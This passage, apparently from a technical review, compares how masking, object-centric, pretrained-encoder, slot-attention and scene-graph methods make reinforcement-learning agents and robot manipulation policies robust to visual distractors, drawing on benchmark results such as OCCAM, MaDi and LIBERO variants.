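The choice of image alteration also affects MaDi's scores. Splice, an alteration that uses colour thresholds set by the designer, raised MaDi's average on the harder video test to 751. But it gave only 313 on the Distracting Control Suite, where the photographs gave 459. The designer must know the scene's colours in advance to set the thresholds, which may explain why splice did worse when the body's colour changed. Some masks trained with splice also turned completely black and hid the body along with the background.

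### A real arm in front of a video

Grooten and colleagues also trained a UR5, an industrial robot arm, to move a camera on its tip towards a red dot on a monitor. The reward counts red pixels in the camera image and gives more weight to those near the centre. The researchers trained the arm for 100,000 steps with a white screen, then tested it with five videos playing behind the dot. The table shows the average reward per step in the last tenth of an episode, when the arm should have reached the dot.

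| Screen | SAC | RAD | SVEA | MaDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.18 | 1.95 |
| Video | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Share kept | 23% | 18% | 40% | 38% |

MaDi earned the most reward with the videos, but it kept about the same share of its white-screen reward as SVEA did. Much of its lead with the videos therefore comes from doing the task better with a white screen. Grooten and colleagues say that the arm often ended near the best position but moved there more slowly than in training. But MaDi's average reward near the end was less than half of what it earned with the white screen, so the arm evidently often stopped short or arrived late.

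Grooten and colleagues chose videos without any strong red, because red pixels elsewhere on the screen would have counted towards the reward. A red object in the video would therefore not strictly have been a distractor. They leave it to future work to test whether MaDi can find the red dot among other red objects, which requires a different reward.

MaDi computes its mask from the same image that the distractor has altered. Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *DeGuV*, criticise this and instead compute the mask from a depth image, which records how far away each surface is. New colours and textures don't change the depth image, so the same mask fits both the original and the altered colour image. *DeGuV* reports better generalization than earlier methods on simulated robot-arm tasks. Because the method also adds contrastive learning, the comparison with MaDi does not by itself show how much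 the depth image contributes.

Agents can also mask the encoder's output instead of the pixels. In *TransMASK*, Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026) train policies by imitation and multiply the image features by a learned mask. They report an improvement of at least 30% over other ways of learning features when irrelevant parts of the scene change. Their method also needs no extra labels or loss.

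### How OCCAM masks everything except objects

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) introduces OCCAM, a method that selects parts of the image without learning which to keep. It uses a detector to draw a box around each moving object in an Atari game and sets every pixel outside the boxes to black. An ordinary PPO agent then learns from the masked images.

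OCCAM has four variants. Object masks keep the pixels inside the box around each object. Binary masks fill each box with solid white, so only its position and size remain. Class masks fill each box with a shade that represents the object's type. Planes use a separate black-and-white image for each type, which takes more computation.

The researchers trained agents on the original games, then changed the graphics. Each score below is the average of the middle half of the results from three training runs.

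| Game | Change | Ordinary images | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | None | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| | Boxers recoloured | −2 | 77 | 96 | 97 | 99 |
| Breakout | None | 290 | 324 | 360 | 271 | 380 |
| | Paddle and ball redder | 52 | 171 | 349 | 289 | 374 |
| Freeway | None | 32 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| | All cars black | 23 | 22 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
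| Riverraid | None | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 |
| | New colours | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 8,164 | 7,995 |

Binary masks, class masks and planes left the agents almost unaffected by these changes because they remove colour from the input. Object masks keep the colours inside the boxes, so they helped much less in Breakout and not at all in Freeway. Most of these changes affect task objects, so they test recognition rather than distraction, like the recolouring in the Distracting Control Suite. AttentionAgent was never tested on changes to task objects.

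Giving an agent object types can introduce a new weakness. In the maze game Amidar, changing the enemies into pigs lowered the score from 526 to 108 for an agent that received a separate plane for each object type. An agent that received binary masks still scored 531 with the pigs. The detector may have put the pigs in a plane that the first agent had not learned to associate with enemies.

The masks can also remove something the agent needs. In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river, but the masks delete the river. Agents with masked images still scored about 8,000 because they could learn the river's usual course by playing. When the experimenters changed the river to a single straight channel, these agents' scores fell to between 2,705 and 2,932, while the agent with ordinary images still scored 6,689.

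The boxes in the experiments come from OCAtari, a software package that supplies consistent object positions for Atari games, so the experiments do not test the detector. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues note in *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that such positions can come directly from the game's internal state, and they describe the extracted objects as relevant to the game. A robot with a camera would have to find objects itself and would sometimes box the wrong ones.

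### When the misleading thing is a detected object

In Pong, OCCAM keeps the opponent's paddle, which an agent can learn to follow instead of the ball, as the experiment described earlier showed. Blüml and colleagues tested two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In the other, the opponent stands still while the ball flies away from it, until the agent hits the ball. Scores range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best). The agent in the last column receives a list of object positions and properties instead of an image.

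| Opponent | Ordinary images | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | List of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Invisible | – | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Sometimes still | −4 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 12 | −21 |

The agent given the list lost almost every point in both altered games. Background pixels cannot be the cause, because its input has no background. It had apparently learned to use the opponent's position, which the list still included.

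The masked agents did much better, although their input also included the opponent. Blüml and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network processes nearby pixels together, so it learns more easily to place the paddle next to the ball it has to hit. This benefit would come from the image format and the network rather than from removing the opponent.

Hiding the opponent did not harm the masked agents, but changing how it moved lowered the scores of three of the four variants by about half or more. Testing only with the opponent hidden would have missed this. But the changed movement may also lead to unfamiliar shots, so the drop cannot be attributed to distraction alone.

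Something other than masking can also produce good results here. An agent trained on ordinary images with another algorithm, C51, scored 18 against the opponent that sometimes stands still, outscoring three of the four masked variants. The ranking of the variants is also unstable. When the game randomly repeated a quarter of the agents' actions, as it had in training, planes scored 17, object masks 12, binary masks 12 and class masks 3.

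An agent's attention can also shift during training. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks agents' attention in three custom versions of Pong. The agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle, and only late in training to their own paddle, at about the time their play improved. A selector tested early in training may therefore favour things it would later ignore.

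### Testing the filters with an added object

None of the three main studies tests agents with an unfamiliar cube that varies in position and appearance and sits among the task objects without covering anything the agents need. Still, the way each filter selects parts of the image suggests where it could fail.

AttentionAgent selects only ten patches of the image and gives their positions to its controller. An object 12 pixels wide and 12 pixels high covers under 2% of the image but overlaps 16 to 25 patches. If those patches get enough votes, they can make up the whole selection and leave the controller with no information about the road. Even a few of them would replace useful patches and change the list of positions.

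MaDi has no such limit, so it can keep the cube visible without hiding anything else. But its masker has three layers of 3-by-3 filters, so each mask value depends on a region of only 7 by 7 pixels. Away from the edges of the image, the masker cannot distinguish a red target from an identical red patch elsewhere. It has to keep both or darken both, and the rest of the network must then determine which one is relevant to the task.

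A depth image helps an agent ignore a poster on the wall, which is almost flat, but a cube on the table changes both the depth and colour images. DeGuV's masker would have to learn that the cube's shape is irrelevant. OCCAM would keep the cube if its detector identified it as an object. With binary masks, the cube would become a white rectangle much like the others, and the agent could no longer use the cube's colour, which might have helped it recognise the cube as irrelevant.

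A paired test of such an agent should record the filter's output as well as the action. The experimenter could then delete the object from that output and rerun the policy on the same frame. If the agent takes the same action as in the clean scene, the policy was responding to the object. If it doesn't, the object may have changed which other parts of the image the filter kept, for example by displacing road patches from AttentionAgent's top ten. The experimenter could check this by restoring the selection from the clean scene.

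## Pretrained encoders and object slots in robot manipulation

Most of the agents described so far learned visual features from images of their own task. A robot policy can instead reuse an encoder already trained on millions of other images. Such an encoder may be better at telling a cube from a ball. Almost all the policies in this section learned by imitation, and only those in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) learned by reinforcement learning. The imitation results show what information a policy can get from an encoder, but a policy that learns from reward may use the same features differently.

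### Fifteen encoders and up to nine added objects

*What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 pretrained encoders on ten tasks. Five tasks come from FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm does things such as opening a microwave or turning a knob. The other five come from Meta-World, a tabletop simulator where a robot arm does things such as hammering a nail or putting a ring on a peg. The team froze each encoder and trained a small network on top of it to copy ten demonstrations. They did three training runs for each task from each of two camera angles, which gave 60 policies per encoder.

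The tests used new lighting, new textures, and one, three or nine added household objects, none of which appeared in training.

Four of the encoders, R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP, were designed for manipulation or control. R3M and VIP learned from first-person videos of people handling objects. The MVP encoders learned to fill in hidden parts of images, many of which also showed people using their hands. R3M and VIP clearly beat the standard encoders in the training scenes, but the best of the four ranked only seventh overall. DINO, which learned from ordinary photographs without labels, did better than R3M, VIP and MVP under every kind of change except distractors in Meta-World.

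That exception matters here, but the distractor score averages over all three levels of clutter, which favours policies that started with high success. As the number of objects grew, success fell less for several transformers trained without labels than for R3M and VIP.

Burns and colleagues conclude that relevant training data mattered less than other choices, such as the network design and how much the training altered the images. Vision transformers did slightly better on average than the older convolutional design of R3M and VIP. DINO learned from crops with changed colours and added blur, while R3M and VIP used only random crops and MVP used no such alterations. An encoder trained to match differently coloured versions of one photograph becomes less sensitive to colour and lighting. This plausibly explains the lighting and texture results, but it doesn't obviously explain how an encoder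 would learn to ignore a distracting object such as a box of sugar. The encoders also differ in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

### Scoring the segmentation ability of attention

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to collect information from them in a summary vector. To score an encoder's segmentation ability, Burns and colleagues took the attention that the summary vector pays to each patch in the last layer, averaged it over the layer's parallel attention heads, and enlarged the result to the size of the image. They turned this map into a mask $A$ and compared it with the labelled outline $B$ of an object in a standard set of photographs, using the Jaccard index:

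$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If the mask covers 100 pixels, the object covers 120, and they share 80, the two together cover 140 pixels and the index is $80/140 = 0.57$. Computing the score requires no robot data or further training.

Among the ten vision transformers, a higher index correlated strongly with higher success under the visual changes. Accuracy at classifying photographs and a preference for shape over texture were both poor predictors of success. Success in the training scenes did not always carry over to the changed scenes, where one version of MVP fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. The transformers with the highest index also remained the most successful as the number of distractors increased.

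Burns and colleagues then trained a real two-armed robot to pick up a screwdriver. The robot succeeded in four of ten trials with MoCo v3, an encoder with a high index, and in none with MVP. This is weak evidence that segmentation affects distraction, because the researchers moved the screwdriver and the light but added no distractors.

### What newer encoders show

Later work does not support choosing an encoder by its segmentation score alone. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang et al., 2026) compared 20 encoders on 24 two-handed tasks in two simulated suites, using cameras mounted on the robot. Published segmentation scores were not associated with task success. At matched model sizes, DINOv3 scored 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than DINOv2 on a standard segmentation test, but its task success was 1.1 to 8.6 points lower on one suite and 18.9 to 22.3 points lower on the other.

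This does not directly contradict the 2023 result, because published scores measure how well an encoder's features support segmentation, not where its attention falls. One of the suites randomises clutter, but the study does not compare the same scenes with and without distractors. On that suite, a better predictor of success was the error of a small network that used the encoder's features to infer the action taken between two observations (inverse dynamics). The rank correlation between this error and success was −0.75, but the encoder with the lowest error was not the most successful.

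Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, measured attention on the task itself. They calculated the share that fell on the robot arm and the objects it handles, and found a correlation of 0.81 with success under new lighting and table textures. They then let the policy learn where to look. Their method keeps the encoder frozen and combines its patch features $F$ using a learned query $q$:

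$$\text{output} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(F W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) F W_V.$$

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are also learned, and $d$ is the length of the query. The softmax gives each patch a weight, and the query learns from the demonstrations to put most of the weight on patches that help predict the action.

The team tested this on a real arm that puts a small box into a tin, using DINOv3 features. Each trial earned half a point for picking the box up and half for placing it. The policy that used the encoder's ordinary summary vector scored 87.5% in clean scenes and 17.5% with up to seven everyday objects added. The policy that used the learned query scored 85% and 75%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the gap is large. A policy's vulnerability to distraction therefore depends heavily on how it extracts information from the encoder's features.

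Encoders made for manipulation have also improved. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, trained an encoder called CAIP to match images with hand movements, mostly from 32,041 hours of first-person video. They placed a red book and a colourful toy tower at random positions in a real robot's work area. The average success rate over three tasks fell from 81% to 53% with CAIP, from 52% to 10% with MVP, and from 36% to 28% with the image encoder of Qwen3.5, a general vision-language model.

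CAIP had the highest success rate both with and without distractors, but adding them lowered its rate by more percentage points than it lowered the Qwen encoder's. Dispensing soap gives the fairest comparison because it is the only task on which CAIP, Qwen and MVP all succeeded more than 70% of the time without distractors. With distractors, CAIP kept 85% of its original success rate on that task, Qwen 83% and MVP 13%. On this task, CAIP's lead over Qwen with distractors comes mainly from its higher success rate without them.

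### How slot attention works

An encoder can give the policy a single vector for the whole image (global features) or a grid of vectors, one for each image patch (dense features). Slot attention instead groups the patches into a small number of vectors called slots, ideally one for each object. A distractor such as a blue cube would then have its own slot, and the policy could learn to ignore it.

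The process starts with a pretrained encoder that turns the image into a few hundred patch vectors. The slots, typically ten, start as random draws from a learned distribution. Each patch $i$ provides a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and each slot $j$ provides a query $q_j$. The method compares every patch with every slot and then updates the slots:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q_j / \sqrt{D})}{\sum_l \exp(k_i \cdot q_l / \sqrt{D})}, \qquad s_j \leftarrow \sum_i A_{ij}\, v_i.$$

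Here $D$ is the length of the queries and keys. For each patch, the weights $A_{ij}$ add up to 1 across the slots, so the slots compete for it. Suppose a patch on the ball has scaled scores of 3 and 1 with two slots. The first slot gets a weight of $e^3/(e^3 + e^1) = 88\%$ and the second gets 12%. The updated slots produce new queries, and the method repeats the comparison, usually for three rounds in total. A slot that already describes part of the ball tends to get the largest weights for the ball's other patches in the next round.

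Training needs no object labels. A decoder reconstructs the encoder's patch vectors from the slots alone, and the reconstruction error trains the slot module. Because there are so few slots, reconstruction is easier when each slot groups patches that belong together. For video, the slots from one frame initialize the slots for the next, which helps each slot stay with the same object.

Nothing in this process removes the distractor. The slots describe the whole scene, and the policy still has to learn which of them matter.

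### Global, dense and slot features compared

*Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea et al., 2025) tested all three kinds of features in Meta-World and on the SO-100, a low-cost real arm. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado et al., 2026) added dense DINOv2 features and experiments on a Franka arm. Both studies kept every encoder frozen and trained the policies without distractors. DINOSAUR and VIDEOSAUR both add slots to DINOv2, and VIDEOSAUR is designed for video. The table shows success rates.

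| Encoder | Features | Meta-World, clean | Meta-World, distractors | SO-100, clean | SO-100, distractors | Franka, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-1 | Global | 50% | 6% | 22% | – | 3% |
| DINOv2 | Global | 71% | 11% | 22% | 0% | – |
| DINOv2 | Dense | – | 39% | – | – | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | Dense | 76% | 4% | 50% | 8% | 15% |
| Theia | Dense | 75% | 65% | 32% | 32% | 6% |
| DINOSAUR | Slots | 73% | 21% | 40% | 18% | 27% |
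| DINOSAUR, robot video | Slots | 76% | 46% | 44% | 28% | 37% |
| VIDEOSAUR | Slots | 63% | 29% | 60% | 26% | – |
| VIDEOSAUR, robot video | Slots | 76% | 49% | 72% | 24% | – |

Slots were clearly best only on the Franka arm. In Meta-World, the dense features of Theia, an encoder that combines knowledge from several others, did best with distractors. Theia also did best with distractors on the SO-100 arm, where its score was low without them but did not fall when they were added. VIDEOSAUR with robot video had the best score on that arm without distractors, but its score fell by two thirds when they were added. Chapin and colleagues suggest that Theia ignores irrelevant patches because one of its source models learned to match images with text. They did not test this, and it doesn't explain Theia's 6% on the Franka arm. Each real-robot figure comes from about 50 trials, so differences of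 a few points mean little.

DINOSAUR and dense DINOv2 are the most informative pair to compare because they share the same encoder. Adding slots raised success with distractors from 6% to 27% on the Franka arm, but lowered it from 39% to 21% in Meta-World. With new table textures in Meta-World, success was 48% with slots and 27% without. Grouping patches into objects therefore protected the policy from changed surfaces more reliably than from added objects. Training the slot module on robot video instead of everyday photographs raised success with distractors in Meta-World from 21% to 46%.

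The 2025 study reports that DINOv2's global features always worked better than its dense features, while the 2026 study reports that the dense features consistently did better. Results from Liang and colleagues support the later finding. When they averaged DINOv2's patch features into a single vector for each camera view, success on their kitchen tasks fell from 32% to 10%.

The 2026 study also tried cutting objects out with a segmentation model and encoding each one separately. The resulting policies failed even in clean scenes. They received each object's appearance but not its location, whereas the Atari agents described earlier could play well from locations and sizes alone. The masks were also unstable from frame to frame. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) uses masks as hints to the encoder and leaves the whole scene visible. In seven simulated settings that tested new object layouts rather than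 added distractors, it succeeded in 60.7% of trials, compared with 50.7% for ordinary DINOv2.

### More objects than slots

Every patch has to go to some slot, so an unfamiliar object can share a slot with a task object. Chapin and colleagues call this slot merging. In a cluttered hammering scene, the slot that should have represented only the hammer also captured a brown box, so the policy received a mixed representation of the two.

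If slots merge because there are too few, adding more should help. Chapin and colleagues tested this in Meta-World with the version of DINOSAUR trained on robot video. They left the slot module unchanged, varied the number of slots from 4 to 20, and trained new policies for each number. With distractors, success was 34% with 4 slots, 46% with 10 and 60% with 20. But in clean scenes, success fell from 76% with 10 slots to about 61% with the larger numbers.

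With 20 slots, the policy therefore performed almost as well with distractors as without them, but it did worse on the distractor-free task than with fewer slots. Chapin and colleagues suggest that in a simple scene, spare slots split one object into several parts, which makes it harder for the policy to extract the relevant information. The best number of slots depends on how cluttered the scene will be, which the designer may not know in advance.

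### An object-centric world model that predicts well but acts poorly

Ferraro and colleagues built DLPWM, a world model that represents each object as a separate vector with distinct parts for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. As in Dreamer, the policy trains on the model's predictions.

DLPWM modelled images well, but its policies earned less reward than DreamerV3's on the cube-lifting task. It reproduced pictures of a simulated arm and a cube slightly better than DreamerV3 on a measure of perceived similarity, and its predictions 15 steps ahead were about as good. It also handled combinations of shape and colour that were absent from its training data. Its policies learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but then had difficulty grasping and lifting it.

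To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched an object. The object's position, size and appearance values began to shift up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close, although they should change only afterward. The researchers suggest that the nearby arm disturbs the object's vector just when the policy needs precise information. They propose giving the policy a running average of each vector alongside the current one, but did not test whether this would restore performance.

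The study used two training runs, and it does not measure distraction directly because it included no distractors. But the fault resembles slot merging because in both, something near an object changes that object's description. A cube beside the ball could plausibly cause the same disturbance, though one on a distant shelf would be less likely to. Ferraro and colleagues also cite earlier object-centric world models that improved control on tasks involving relations between objects, so the weakness may not affect every design.

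### Scene graphs with three to nine extra objects

A scene graph represents each object as a node and connects the nodes with edges. In *SIR* (Mattes, Schwab and colleagues, 2026), each node holds an encoding of the object's cropped image and the coordinates of its bounding box, and the edges hold the distances between objects. A small network passes information along the edges and averages the nodes into one vector for an imitation policy.

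The full graph keeps every object. SIR scores the nodes using the written instruction and keeps only the highest-scoring ones before any information passes between them. The designer sets how many to keep for each task, and an extra loss favours objects relevant to the instruction. The top-k variant lacks both kinds of guidance, and the threshold variant keeps every node above a fixed score.

The team ran tests on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, with two training runs and 100 trials. They then added three to nine objects that had not appeared in training.

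| Policy input | Without added objects | With 3–9 added objects | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 14.8% | 11.5% | −3.3 |
| Full graph | 17.0% | 16.3% | −0.7 |
| Graph, threshold | 17.2% | 16.7% | −0.5 |
| Graph, top-k | 18.4% | 15.5% | −2.9 |
| SIR | 19.5% | 19.2% | −0.3 |

The image policy lost 3.3 points, or 22% of its success, while three of the four graph policies lost almost nothing. The fourth, the top-k variant, was less robust, so using a graph does not guarantee robustness. This variant may let new objects take the places of relevant ones, as could happen with AttentionAgent's ten patches.

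All the success rates are very low, however. Eight of the 24 tasks involve picking up and placing objects, and no policy averaged more than about 1% success on them, so distractors could hardly lower performance on a third of the tasks. The averages also combine opposite changes. On the four door tasks, SIR's success rate fell from 30.3% to 23.1%, about as large a drop as the image policy's. Gains on other tasks, such as turning knobs, offset most of this loss, though there is no obvious reason why clutter would make knobs easier to turn.

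The main experiments also gave the graph policies exact object masks from the simulator, which helped them find the objects. When Mattes and colleagues tested two full-graph policies with a detector's predicted masks instead, success fell from 16.7% to 12.3% for one and from 15.9% to 12.5% for the other. Even without distractors, both then scored below the image policy's 14.8%, although they had not trained on the detector's imperfect masks.

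Some of SIR's robustness may come from ignoring the scene. On a task that requires closing a cabinet or microwave door, it kept almost only the robot's own nodes and dropped both the cabinet and the microwave, yet still succeeded in 65.5% of trials. Mattes and colleagues conclude that the doors' positions in the training data were so predictable that the policy could follow a fixed movement. Added objects would hardly affect such a policy unless they blocked its path, but it also wouldn't adjust its movement if the door were moved.

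## Where the object stands, what it resembles and how many there are

Researchers have run far more tests with added objects on robot policies trained by imitation than on reinforcement-learning agents. The policies below were trained by imitation, with one exception noted where it appears. Their results are still relevant to distraction in general, because the test for whether an irrelevant object changes a finished policy's actions is the same however the policy was trained. Some of these tests change an object's position and its appearance in separate conditions, which the reinforcement-learning studies rarely do.

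These results may not fully carry over to reinforcement learning, because demonstrations often show the target in almost the same place every time, which lets a policy succeed by memorising that place. A reward-trained agent could do the same in equally uniform scenes, but many reinforcement-learning tasks put the target somewhere new in each episode.

### New objects, new surfaces and a new camera angle

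*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee et al., 2023) compared unfamiliar distractors with other visual changes. A mobile robot trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations of various skills had to pick up one of six named objects, such as a drink can, from a countertop. The original scenes already contained other objects, so the distractor test replaced these with unfamiliar ones.

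| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distractor objects | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |

On the real robot, distractors did much less harm than a new table surface or camera angle. Their rank among the milder changes is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 36 trials each for distractors and backgrounds, which would mean the results differed by only three trials. In simulation, new backgrounds were harder than new distractors. Xie and colleagues suggest that the real robot handled new backgrounds better because its demonstrations contained many different backgrounds.

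The background and table tests used the same patterned paper, first on the wall behind the counter and then on the counter itself. Success was 88.9% with the paper on the wall and 52.8% with it under the objects. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a background position and a position in the task scene, though it tests a surface rather than an object. The demonstrations also covered only three tables, so the counter may have been harder partly because the policy had seen less variety there.

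Adding new distractors to a new table texture gave a success rate of 50.0%, close to the 52.8% for the texture alone. If each change had cut success by the same proportion as it did alone, the rate would have been about 46%, but a few dozen trials are too few to distinguish 46% from 50%. In simulation, 16 of 21 pairs of changes gave results within 6% of those for the harder change alone. Losses compounded much more clearly in the Distracting Control Suite.

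The choice of demonstrations had a large effect on how well policies handled distractors. A policy trained only on demonstrations from the test setting succeeded in 75.0% of trials with new distractors. A policy trained on an equally large mix of demonstrations, mostly from other tasks and places, succeeded in 44.4%. The two policies did about equally well under most other changes.

### Six kinds of distractor

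*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) separates resemblance from position more finely. It builds on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects, and tests six models on 40 tasks. Three of the models are VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_{0.5}$ and its predecessor $\pi_0$). The other three are world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. All six learned from LIBERO's standard demonstrations.

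Four of the six distractors share the target's category, colour, shape or affordance (what one can do with an object, such as pour from it). The fifth stands where the target usually stands, and the sixth blocks the arm's usual path. Each percentage below is based on 400 episodes, with ten trials per task.

| Distractor | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ | FastWAM | LingBot-VA | LaWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
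| None | 97.0% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Same category | 80.0% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Same colour | 92.8% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Same shape | 88.5% | 91.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Same affordance | 93.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 86.8% | 94.3% |
| At the target's usual place | 4.3% | 22.3% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| On the arm's usual path | 31.8% | 36.0% | 38.5% | 47.5% | 34.8% |

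The sixth model, $\pi_0$, had the lowest average over the six distractors, at 61.3%, and succeeded in 25.3% of episodes with its path blocked.

Objects that resembled the target lowered success by 3 to 17 percentage points. The benchmark has no condition with an object that shares nothing with the target, so some of this loss could come from the presence of any extra object rather than from resemblance.

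Placing a distractor where the target usually stands lowered success by 75 to 94 points. The benchmark also records what the gripper touched. The gripper touched only the distractor much more often in this case than when the distractor shared the target's colour or shape. In those cases, it usually still went for the target.

The researchers repeated the position test on a real Franka arm with $\pi_{0.5}$ and LaWAM. They moved the target a short distance and put another object where it had been. Over two tasks with ten trials each, $\pi_{0.5}$'s successes fell from 20 to 1 and LaWAM's from 16 to 0.

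A blocked path is a different problem from distraction, because the arm should change its action to go around the object. *RoboPRO* (2026) deliberately places obstacles in the space that the arm sweeps through in a successful demonstration, so a policy has to avoid them. The 25% to 48% success rates with a blocked path therefore mainly measure how well the policies avoid obstacles.

### Moving the target without a distractor

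*LIBERO-VPro* concludes from the position test that the policies rely on learned positions instead of locating the target each time. That seems right, but the test puts a distractor in the target's place and so also moves the target. The benchmark reports no condition in which only the target moves, so the low scores could come from the distractor, the target's move, or both.

Other studies include this control. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) shifted the target by set distances and found that OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed beyond 0.2 of the benchmark's units and $\pi_{0.5}$ beyond about 0.4. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) calculated that 0.1 units is 7 centimetres and ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same scenes, with 200 episodes for each distance and direction. They compared it with their own policy, RageVLA, trained on demonstrations with rearranged objects.

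| Target moved by | $\pi_{0.5}$, first direction | $\pi_{0.5}$, second direction | RageVLA, first direction | RageVLA, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7.0% | 86.5% | 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 44.5% | 26.0% |

At 35 centimetres, half of the episodes were impossible for any policy, for example because the target started out of reach. But $\pi_{0.5}$, which solved every episode with the target in its usual place, already failed nearly all of them at 28 centimetres, where few or none were impossible.

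When the target and another object swapped places, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 19.5% of episodes. That is within the range of success rates for moving the target alone by 21 to 28 centimetres, so there is no sign that putting another object in its old place lowered success much further. It is also close to the 22.3% that $\pi_{0.5}$ scored in *LIBERO-VPro*, but that benchmark covers more tasks and does not report how far its targets moved. If they moved only 7 centimetres, most of the loss would have to come from the distractor.

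The arm seems to move to memorised positions. Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene, and the policy still closed the gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put a tin of soup there instead, it picked up the soup. A policy that repeats a learned movement will touch whatever is in the target's usual place, so the contact data from *LIBERO-VPro* don't show that the distractor attracted the gripper.

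*LIBERO-Plus* separately tests the effects of adding objects, drawn from a set of 416 that the policies have never seen, and of moving and turning the target. For five of its ten models, adding objects lowered success only slightly, while moving the target lowered it a great deal. One of the five, RIPT-VLA, had further training by reinforcement learning, so the pattern isn't limited to models trained purely by imitation. Across both kinds of layout change, RIPT-VLA lost 21.0 points and OpenVLA-OFT, which had no such training, lost 20.0.

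Failing to follow a moved target is the opposite of distraction, but it also casts doubt on the high scores with look-alikes. In another test, *LIBERO-VPro* hid some or all of the target in the camera images during parts of the task, and average success stayed between 81% and 93%. A policy that can succeed while barely seeing its target is unlikely to respond to a similar object elsewhere. Measuring selectivity would help distinguish this insensitivity from an ability to tell the objects apart.

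RageVLA shows that a policy can avoid the problem. It was trained with objects placed at random throughout the workspace, and it receives a list of detected objects with their positions. It succeeded in 96.5% of episodes both when the target was in its usual place and when two objects had swapped places. When Singh and Kanjilal gave the policy wrong positions but left the camera images unchanged, success in the usual layout fell to 21.5%, so the policy was acting on the positions it received. They did not test the random placement and the object list separately. The detector recognises only LIBERO's own objects, so these results don't show how the policy would respond to an unfamiliar one.

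### Look-alikes beside a target that stays in place

A fair test of a nearby distractor adds it without moving the target. In *Veo-Act*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm with a dexterous hand in pairs of scenes, one with a second object and one without. The target started in the same position in both. They ran $\pi_{0.5}$ 30 times in each condition and recorded whether it completed the task and whether it reached the target before any other object.

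| Second object | Task completed without it | Task completed with it | Reached target first without it | Reached target first with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar colour and shape, near the target | 97% | 40% | 97% | 47% |
| Visible to the wrist camera when the target is not | 97% | 33% | 100% | 37% |
| On the path to the target | 33% | 0% | 37% | 3% |

The first row is strong evidence of distraction by an object in the foreground. The pairs included a mango with a potato and a tomato with a red cube. The policy failed 18 times, usually because it did not go to the correct object first. Only two failures came from grasping or placing the object, which the task also requires.

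However, an object did not have to resemble the target to cause a loss. The loss was about as large in the second row, where the researchers chose the objects at random. It probably arose there because the wrist camera showed the wrong object and not the target. The third row is harder to interpret because the policy did poorly even without the second object, and because the arm could bump into that object.

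Zhang and colleagues designed these scenes to expose known weaknesses, so the losses do not represent ordinary clutter. In their remedy, a video generator first produces a clip of the hand completing the task. The robot follows the movement in that clip until it is close to the object, and then the same $\pi_{0.5}$ policy takes over. With a similar object nearby, this raised success from 40% to 93%, which suggests that $\pi_{0.5}$ could handle the target well enough once the hand was close to it. Generating the clip and converting it into actions took almost a minute before the robot could move.

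These results look very different from the mild effect of look-alikes in *LIBERO-VPro*. Familiar layouts probably explain part of the difference, since a policy that has learned where the target stands does not have to tell two similar objects apart. They can't explain all of it, because when *LENS* (2026) added copies of the target bowl to scenes from one part of LIBERO, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 85% to 50%. The instructions in those scenes identify the bowl by its position relative to other things, so additional bowls may make them harder to follow. The 85% success rate without copies is also lower than in *LIBERO-VPro*, which suggests that the set-ups differed.

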